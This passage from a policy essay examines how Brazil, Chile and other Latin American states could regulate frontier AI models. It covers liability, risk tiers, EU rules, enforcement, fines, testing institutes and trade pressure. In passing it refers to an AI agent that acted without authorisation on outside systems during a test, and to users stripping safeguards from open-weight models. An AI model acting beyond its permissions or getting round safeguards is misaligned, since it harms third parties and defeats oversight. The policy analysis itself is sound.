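Courts in the region can often act before harm occurs, although critics of the rights-based approach say that rights help people only after they have suffered harm. Brazil's 1985 law on public civil actions lets prosecutors, public defenders and associations sue to protect interests that belong to no one in particular, such as clean air, and a judge can stop an activity before it does damage. Colombia's *acción popular* works similarly. A Brazilian prosecutor with good evidence that a chatbot gave real help to would-be poisoners could ask a judge to suspend it based on the public's right to life, without naming a victim.

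Strict liability can also prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid one. And governments have duties of their own. In Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, issued in November 2017, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights answered Colombia's questions about what states must do to protect the environment. The Court held that states must prevent significant environmental harm to people's lives and physical integrity, including harm that private companies cause and harm beyond the state's borders. It gave states five tasks:

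- regulate dangerous activities;
- supervise and monitor them;
- require and approve environmental impact assessments;
- prepare contingency plans;
- mitigate damage that has occurred.

The Court said that the required level of supervision depends on the level of risk, and that the measures a state must take may change with scientific knowledge. The opinion also covers precaution, which PastPaperHero's study guide, *Advisory Opinion on the Environment and Human Rights*, summarises as a duty to act on serious risks before irreversible harm occurs, even if scientists are still uncertain.

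These tasks would amount to a fairly complete safety law if applied to frontier models. The Court was writing about the environment, so applying them to AI is an analogy, but its reasoning rests on the general duty to protect life. The analogy is close for an engineered pathogen, which endangers people much as a toxic spill does, and looser for an agent that breaks into computers. It also raises a problem for El Salvador, which is a party to the American Convention, because its rule imposes duties only once objective data show a material risk, which is close to the opposite of precaution.

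Under the opinion, however, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct only if the authorities knew or should have known of a real and imminent danger to the life of a specific person or group, they failed to take reasonable measures, and there is a causal link to the harm. The Court warned against placing an impossible or disproportionate burden on governments, and the duty is to make an effort, not to guarantee results. OC-23/17 therefore gives legislators a good reason to write rules for frontier models and gives litigants an argument when there are no such rules, but it can't replace them.

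Private lawsuits have more serious problems. After a biological attack, the victims would have to show which model the attacker used, what it contributed, and that the attacker would have failed without it. Under the Senate text, a Brazilian judge could reverse the burden of proof, which would help victims suing a company that keeps records of its users' conversations. But if the attacker ran an open model at home, there may be no records to produce.

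Damages also stop working as an incentive once the harm exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a one in a thousand chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can never pay more than $10 billion, so its expected liability is at most $10 million a year. If it considered only its legal costs, it would spend up to $10 million a year on preventing the disaster, although preventing it is worth $1 billion a year. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover all of it.

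The hardest problem is that people can't claim a right against a danger they don't know about. The prosecutor in Brasília can ask for an order only if she learns what the model can do, and usually only the developer knows. Some developers publish part of this information. Anthropic, for example, says it issues risk reports every three to six months. But if prosecutors based lawsuits on such reports, other companies would have a reason to publish less. Ronaldo Lemos raised this objection when the ANPD acted against Meta.

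Rights can thus justify preventive rules and determine who may enforce them, but they do not produce the evidence a court would need. To obtain that evidence, a law has to require developers to test their models and report the results.

### The same test for risk tiers

Tiers based on use do no better, and they do worse with companion chatbots. None of the four texts lists these chatbots as high-risk, although they may harm more people than many of the listed systems. The lists mostly contain systems that make or support official and commercial decisions.

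A legislature could easily add "making weapons" to the list of prohibited uses, but the person who makes the weapon is already committing a serious crime, and the developer can truthfully say that it does not use the model that way. In the test incident, no deployer had chosen a use that a regulator could have classified. With open weights, the law would have to classify each user's activity, and the most dangerous users would hide what they were doing.

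Assessing risks before they materialise, the method behind the tiers, is more useful than the tiers themselves. Ferrigno and colleagues recommend a "what-if" analysis that starts with broad scenarios and divides them into specific ones, and they think it necessary even at the development stage. A developer that had to do this for a new model would probably think of biological weapons but might still miss other dangers. For example, a list of scenarios for how customers will use a model would be unlikely to have included a misunderstanding about whether a test environment was connected to the internet.

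Risk tiers remain useful for ordinary systems, because a regulator can inspect recruitment software without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain. But both tiers and rights to an explanation fail on frontier systems, because they depend on someone putting the model to a particular use.

### What the European rules for frontier models leave out

The EU's rules have the opposite weakness. The safety chapter of its Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination. The final version requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but lets them decide for themselves whether a problem such as discrimination is serious enough to count as systemic. Critics say this sidelines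 harms that people already suffer.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the problem to the AI Act itself. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An older or smaller model can discriminate just as badly, so the harm may fall outside the definition even if it affects millions of people. If many employers and banks use the same biased model, a person it misjudges may be refused by all of them, which the paper counts as one kind of systemic risk. The paper also describes risks that arise when a model becomes part of a large platform, and gives the sexual images Grok generated on X as a nearly perfect example.

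They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act expressly covers fundamental rights, elections and the protection of minors, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The same share would be roughly 21 million people in Brazil and 2 million in Chile. A threshold based on user numbers would cover a very popular companion chatbot, whatever its capability, but not an agent that is still in testing and has no users.

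The Code's focus on four risks is reasonable, because a small AI Office can't examine everything, Europe already has laws against discrimination, and a mistake about biological weapons may be impossible to correct. But a Latin American legislature that copied only those four would neglect what its own voters complain about most. Brazil's Senate text is better on this point, because its definition of systemic risk covers serious discrimination caused by a model of any size.

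### A clause that would close the gap

The gap in the Latin American texts comes mainly from what triggers their duties, when those duties apply and who bears them, and much less from the decision to start with rights. The European Commission's 2021 proposal was risk-based and had the same gap, which the EU narrowed by adding developer duties that depend on a model's capabilities. Brazil's bill defines systemic risk only in terms of fundamental rights, and that definition still covers a biological attack. However, the bill contains no duties to look for such a danger and reduce it before release.

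Framing a law around rights influences what its drafters notice. A drafter who starts with the example of a refused loan will write careful rules about decisions but may never think about an AI laboratory's test environment. Drafters who do notice a problem there can still solve it in the language of rights.

The clause could begin by giving everyone a right to protection from serious, foreseeable harm that general-purpose models may do to life, health, safety and equal treatment. It would then place duties on the developer of any model that can give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, can break into computer systems without supervision, or is used by more than a tenth of the population. A developer would also have to test for either ability whenever a model's training passed a computation threshold, since nobody would otherwise know whether the model had it.

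A developer covered by the clause would have to:

- test the model before release for dangerous abilities, discrimination and harm to minors, and send the results to the regulator;
- reduce the risks it finds, and hold the model back if they remain above a limit that the regulator sets;
- contain the model during tests and internal use, and promptly report any unauthorised action on someone else's systems;
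- assume, before publishing weights, that some users will remove the safeguards.

Prosecutors, public defenders and associations could go to court to enforce these duties without waiting for a victim. This would suit Brazil best, since its courts already hear such cases. Its Congress could add the clause to the bill's section on general-purpose systems. Chile would have to create both the duties and the right to sue, and El Salvador would have to amend its decree.

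The first condition should name specific abilities rather than refer to "the most advanced" models, the wording the EU's definition uses. A model that only one laboratory could build this year may be free to download two years later. A definition that covers only the most advanced models would stop covering it just as it became available to everyone, although it would be no less dangerous.

The clause would have drawbacks. Regulators would need expert help to set the limit on risk, and they would sometimes delay a useful model for no good reason. They would also have to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens could help an attacker. The public would get a summary. The prosecutor in Brasília would need confidential access to the full results, because she would otherwise have the right to sue but no evidence to present.

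## Whether countries without frontier developers can enforce these rules

A duty to test models before release does little for Latin America unless a regulator there can enforce it against a company in California or China. The company's researchers, servers and most of its money are abroad. It mainly has customers in the region, so a regulator's strongest threat is to block its access to them. Meta withdrew its AI tools from Brazil in 2024 and negotiated with the data protection authority (ANPD), although the daily fine it faced was under US$10,000.

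### Reaching a company abroad

Brazil's data protection law (LGPD) applies to any company that offers services to people in Brazil or uses data collected there. Law 15.211, on children's safety online, also applies wherever the provider is based. The Senate text defines its scope only as AI "in Brazil". A court would probably accept that this covers a model that a Californian laboratory sells to Brazilian banks, but the laboratory could spend a long time disputing it. Congress could prevent the dispute by copying the LGPD's wording.

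A regulator also needs someone to receive its orders. Law 15.211 requires foreign providers to keep a legal representative in Brazil who can accept official notices and answer for the company. The chapter on supervision in Gomes's version of the AI bill has no such rule. Such a rule could have helped the authorities in January 2026, when X's Brazilian subsidiary told them that a different company ran Grok.

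In August 2024 the Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block X, which had closed its office in Brazil and had not named a representative there. X returned in October, after it named a representative, paid its fines and blocked the accounts that the court wanted removed.

Blocking a model is harder than blocking a social network. Many businesses reach their models through a cloud service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an internet provider can't block that traffic without disrupting many other services on the same cloud. The Senate text allows a better method, which is to act against distributors. Anyone who makes an AI system available for others to use is a distributor and faces the same penalties as a developer. The bill exempts companies that only store and transport data, but a cloud company that sells access to a model does more than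 that. The ANPD could therefore order the cloud companies, which have Brazilian subsidiaries, to stop supplying the model. It could not stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

Suspending a popular model would also hurt the hospitals and banks that rely on it, and the more they rely on it, the more a regulator will hesitate. The Senate text allows partial suspensions, so the ANPD could begin by blocking only new customers or one dangerous function.

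Governments can also bargain as customers. A health ministry that buys access to a model can require the developer to share its test results, report incidents and give notice before an update. Such a contract would have helped the Peruvian hospital whose triage tool changed without warning, and it works even where the law doesn't reach the developer. One ministry that buys through a reseller has little bargaining power, though, so a government would do better to negotiate for all its agencies at once, which requires knowing which systems they use.

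### What a fine would cost

The Senate text is unclear about the maximum fine. The 2023 jurists' draft, as quoted by the law firm BMA, limited fines to R$50 million per infraction and, for companies, to 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. By June 2024, according to the law firm Covington, the maximum was R$50 million or 2% of gross revenue. Gomes's version of December 2024 keeps the phrase "limited, in total, to R$50 million" but adds a stray "or" before the 2%, which still applies to revenue in Brazil.

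R$50 million is probably the ceiling, because the same article later refers to "the total limit" when it caps the fines that the ANPD can impose to make a company obey an order. The word "or" could instead mean that the higher figure applies, as in the EU.

For example, a foreign laboratory might have worldwide revenue of US$50 billion, including US$1 billion from Brazil, while a Brazilian start-up might have revenue of R$10 million. On 4 December 2026, US$1 was worth R$5.66.

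| Rule | Maximum for the laboratory | Maximum for the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Senate text, with R$50 million as the ceiling | R$50 million (US$8.8 million) | R$200,000 |
| Senate text, if the higher figure applies | R$113 million (US$20 million) | R$50 million |
| EU rules for general-purpose models: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | US$1.5 billion | €15 million |

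The laboratory earns US$8.8 million in about an hour and a half. The EU's maximum fine is 170 times as high and equals 11 days of the laboratory's revenue. Even if the ANPD could charge the full 2% of Brazilian revenue, the fine would be one seventy-fifth of the EU's maximum. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) calls R$50 million proportionate for a multinational, but a company of this size could treat it as an ordinary business cost. The second reading would allow the ANPD to fine the start-up five times its annual revenue, although the regulator would have to consider the start-up's finances and keep the penalty proportionate.

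The R$50 million limit applies to each infraction, so fines for several violations can add up to more than that. The LGPD has the same limit, so the R$153.7 million fine on TikTok presumably covers more than one infraction. Daily fines help less because they count towards the limit. At the ANPD's recent rate of about R$137,000 a day, they would reach it in a year, after which the company could continue to disobey without paying more.

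A suspension would cost the laboratory far more than a fine. The laboratory earns about US$2.7 million a day in Brazil, so losing that market for four days would cost it more than the maximum fine on the better reading. The ANPD could order a suspension before finishing a case if it had good reason to fear irreparable harm. It also wouldn't need to collect money abroad, where courts often refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

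If deputies want the fine itself to deter large developers, they could base it on worldwide revenue and remove the ceiling. For companies that give their products away, they could also borrow from Law 15.211, which allows fines based on the number of registered users when a provider has no revenue in Brazil.

### Who would do the testing

A provisional measure of September 2025, which has the force of law while Congress considers it, turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency and provided for 200 specialist posts. These specialists have to cover data protection and children's online safety in a country of more than 200 million people, and under the Senate text they would also supervise AI. Data Privacy Brasil told deputies in 2025 that the ANPD's work and existing legal tools were not enough to deal with several AI companies adopting the same practice, as when X, LinkedIn and Meta all began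 using people's data for training by default.

The Senate text would give the ANPD powers that partly make up for its lack of staff. It could accredit outside institutions, such as universities, to carry out audits. It would also have to accept anonymous reports, which might come from a laboratory's employees. But its express power to audit covers only high-risk systems and those that produce "relevant legal effects". A frontier model that poses a systemic risk under the bill's definition may be neither, and its developer would argue that this power does not cover it.

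The ANPD would also share responsibility for AI with the sector regulators. In its *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025), Data Privacy Brasil asks whether the ANPD's role as regulator of areas the sector regulators don't cover conflicts with its power to set general rules for them. The government's companion bill may add to the confusion about priorities, because its opening article puts "Development" before "Regulation" in the name of the system of regulators. IAB, a lawyers' institute, reproduces that article in *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), its request for an opinion on the bill.

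Brazil's difficulties are common. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries on how well they protect people from harm by AI, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The average score was about 35 out of 100. Researchers found evidence that governments were carrying out 55% of active policies, and 45% of those in the Global South. Only 28 countries had independent oversight bodies, and fewer than one in five required governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems.

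These figures measure governments' policies and institutions, not the safety of particular models, and they may omit government work that leaves no public evidence. The gap in legal force is wider than the gap between 55% and 45%, since binding rules covered 58% of the policy areas with active frameworks in the Global North and 22% in the Global South.

In a foreword to the index, the philanthropist Vilas Dhar attributes this second gap to weak bargaining power, since governments in the South have to regulate technologies they depend on and can't replace. Dhar praises Peru for writing one of the South's most comprehensive binding AI laws. But Peru's regulation has no fines and no clear duties for foreign developers, so the praise applies more to its duties for local organisations than to its control over frontier laboratories.

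No Latin American country appears to have a public body that can test frontier models for dangerous abilities. None was among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024, and none appears to have joined since. Kenya was a founding member, so a country doesn't need frontier developers of its own to take part.

Digital Watch reports that the lawyers in the International Bar Association's analysis who warned about the strain of European-style duties also think the EU's model suits the region's legal culture, particularly in data protection and cybersecurity. Their warning applies mostly to the high-risk tier. The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to fall in that tier, while 33% of European start-ups surveyed thought theirs would, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios. If Brazilian firms are equally unsure,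 the ANPD could spend most of its time answering their questions. Rules for frontier models would cover perhaps a dozen developers, so enforcing them would take far fewer officials, but those officials would need rare skills.

### Leaving it to Europe

One response is to rely on the EU to regulate frontier developers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU standards to other countries. Companies often prefer to make one product that satisfies the strictest large market. If the EU requires Anthropic to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, Brazilians benefit from the same test, and the ANPD doesn't have to hire experts to run it.

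This works for measures that a developer builds into the model, but it fails when the developer can easily treat countries differently. When Meta planned in 2024 to train AI on people's posts, it emailed notices to Europeans but not to Brazilians. A developer could similarly switch off a risky function in Europe and leave it on in Peru. If the Commission ordered a model off the European market, the developer could still sell it everywhere else.

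European regulators may also fail to test for the risks that matter in Latin America. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English or French might answer it in Quechua, and European regulators have no particular reason to check. Okolo and Raji report that critics of the Brussels Effect consider European rules poorly suited to the economies, social norms and enforcement capacity of poorer countries.

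Latin American governments can use Europe's work without depending on it completely. A law could require any developer that reports a model or an incident to the Commission to send the same documents to the national regulator. The AI Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. Brazil could ask for one now, before the Chamber votes on the AI bill. It would have to show that the ANPD can keep the files safe, and it would receive only what the Commission had managed to obtain.

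### Testing at home or together

A national or regional institute could check what the Europeans miss. It could test a model on the day of release, using ordinary accounts as the ANPD did with Grok, and in the languages people in the region speak. It could also examine open-weight models without anyone's permission, including with their safeguards removed, and warn hospitals and banks early about any problems it finds.

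Suppose several governments shared an institute that each year spent US$150,000 on each of its 40 specialists and another US$4 million on computing. It would cost US$10 million a year, or about 1.5 cents for each of the region's 650 million people. Even if Brazil paid for all of it, it would spend only about 2.4% of the average yearly tax breaks originally estimated for data centres under Redata.

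The region has some of the people needed to test AI models. Digital Watch notes that Chile helped launch Latam-GPT, an open-source language model trained on Latin American data. Engineers who can train a model can learn to test one. But testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks or pathogens also requires security experts and biologists, and foreign laboratories would pay many of these people more.

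Politics is a bigger obstacle to a common regulator than money. Chile's government wants a law without risk categories, the Argentine government promises light regulation, and El Salvador's agency has barred itself from demanding model weights. These governments are unlikely to agree on a regulator soon. They could more easily agree on an institute that only tests systems and publishes the results, since each country could then decide what to do with them.

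Regulators would still have trouble getting access to unreleased models. Laboratories have let the British and American institutes test some models before release under voluntary agreements, but they have less reason to do so for a new institute in São Paulo or Santiago. Brazil's Congress could make early access a condition of selling advanced models in the country. A smaller country that tried this alone would risk getting the model late or not at all, which is the best argument for acting together.

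### Agreements between governments

In October 2023, ministers and officials from about 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI and agreed to work towards an intergovernmental council on AI for the region. Such a council would be well suited to hosting a joint institute, but the declaration isn't binding and creates no duties for developers.

BRICS is a group of countries that includes Brazil and China, which produces the best open-weight models. Its leaders issued a statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Data Privacy Brasil cites the statement's section on digital sovereignty to support adding "technological sovereignty and autonomy" to the principles in Brazil's AI bill. Sovereignty is a good reason for Brazil to make its own decisions about foreign models, but it doesn't determine which models are too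 dangerous to release. Brazil could use BRICS to ask Chinese developers to test open-weight models for dangerous abilities before publishing them and to share the results.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Of these, disclosure would help Latin America most, because its regulators now learn about dangerous capabilities from the press or from what companies choose to publish. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico are G20 members and can ask for reports to go to every government whose people use a model. Chile, Colombia, Peru and El Salvador are not members and would have to rely on those three to ask.

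Any compact has to be acceptable to both the United States and China, which will probably make it vague. G20 texts also have little force in domestic politics. Brazil's AI bill lost its article on information integrity despite the G20's support for the idea, which Gomes cited in 2024.

Okolo and Raji object that international AI frameworks are gaining influence without the participation of most countries of the Global Majority, their term for socioeconomically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Participation would be more useful to these countries if they could also check what developers disclose. A government with its own testers could tell when a disclosure left out something important, rather than having to trust the developer or another state.

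### Trade pressure and the vote of 3 December

Trade agreements can limit what regulators may demand. Digital Watch's *Unveiling Trade Secrets* records a forum session where speakers criticised rules that stop governments from requiring access to source code. Chile, Mexico and Peru belong to the Pacific trade agreement CPTPP, which restricts such demands for mass-market software owned by companies in other member countries. The United States isn't a member, so an American laboratory can't rely on that clause unless a company in a member country owns the software. Mexico's agreement with the United States and Canada has a similar rule but lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation.

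These clauses limit safety testing less than they might seem to, because an inspector can test a model by giving it tasks, without seeing its code. At the same session, an Argentine researcher described how the delivery company Rappi assigned deliveries in Buenos Aires only to riders who kept moving. This exposed them to more traffic and wasted fuel, and the company changed the algorithm after the riders protested. The researcher argued that the state could have prevented the harm by asking for the algorithm or an explanation of what it did, and the explanation alone would have been enough.

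Tariffs are a more serious threat. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazilian practices, including digital trade, under a law that allows the United States to retaliate. A government considering rules for American AI companies has to weigh the damage tariffs could do to its farmers and manufacturers.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed the digital competition bill, PL 4675/25, on 3 December 2026, despite US trade pressure. Two days earlier, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) had reported that this pressure was growing. The bill resembles the EU's Digital Markets Act and faces resistance from American technology companies, according to *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

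The bill would create a new unit in the competition authority, Cade, with power to propose special obligations for the largest digital companies. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, Cade could consider only groups with yearly revenue above R$50 billion worldwide or at least R$5 billion in Brazil. Meta, Amazon, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft all easily exceed the first figure. The larger independent AI laboratories may exceed it too, but a company must also control access to a digital ecosystem and meet several other conditions, such as operating in markets that connect different groups of users. A laboratory that mainly sells access to a model might not meet these conditions. Because the bill concerns competition, it also wouldn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

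The vote is good evidence that American pressure doesn't stop the Chamber from acting. It is weaker evidence about the final result, because the Senate still has to consider the bill and the pressure may increase. The competition bill also had advantages that the AI bill lacks: a finished text, the prospect of gains for Brazilian companies, and similar laws in Germany, Japan and Britain that its supporters could point to. The disputes over copyright in the AI bill would exist even without any threat from Washington.

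Brazil is also in a stronger position than most of its neighbours. It sends roughly an eighth of its exports to the United States, while Mexico sends about four fifths, so Mexican legislators would risk far more by passing the same bill.
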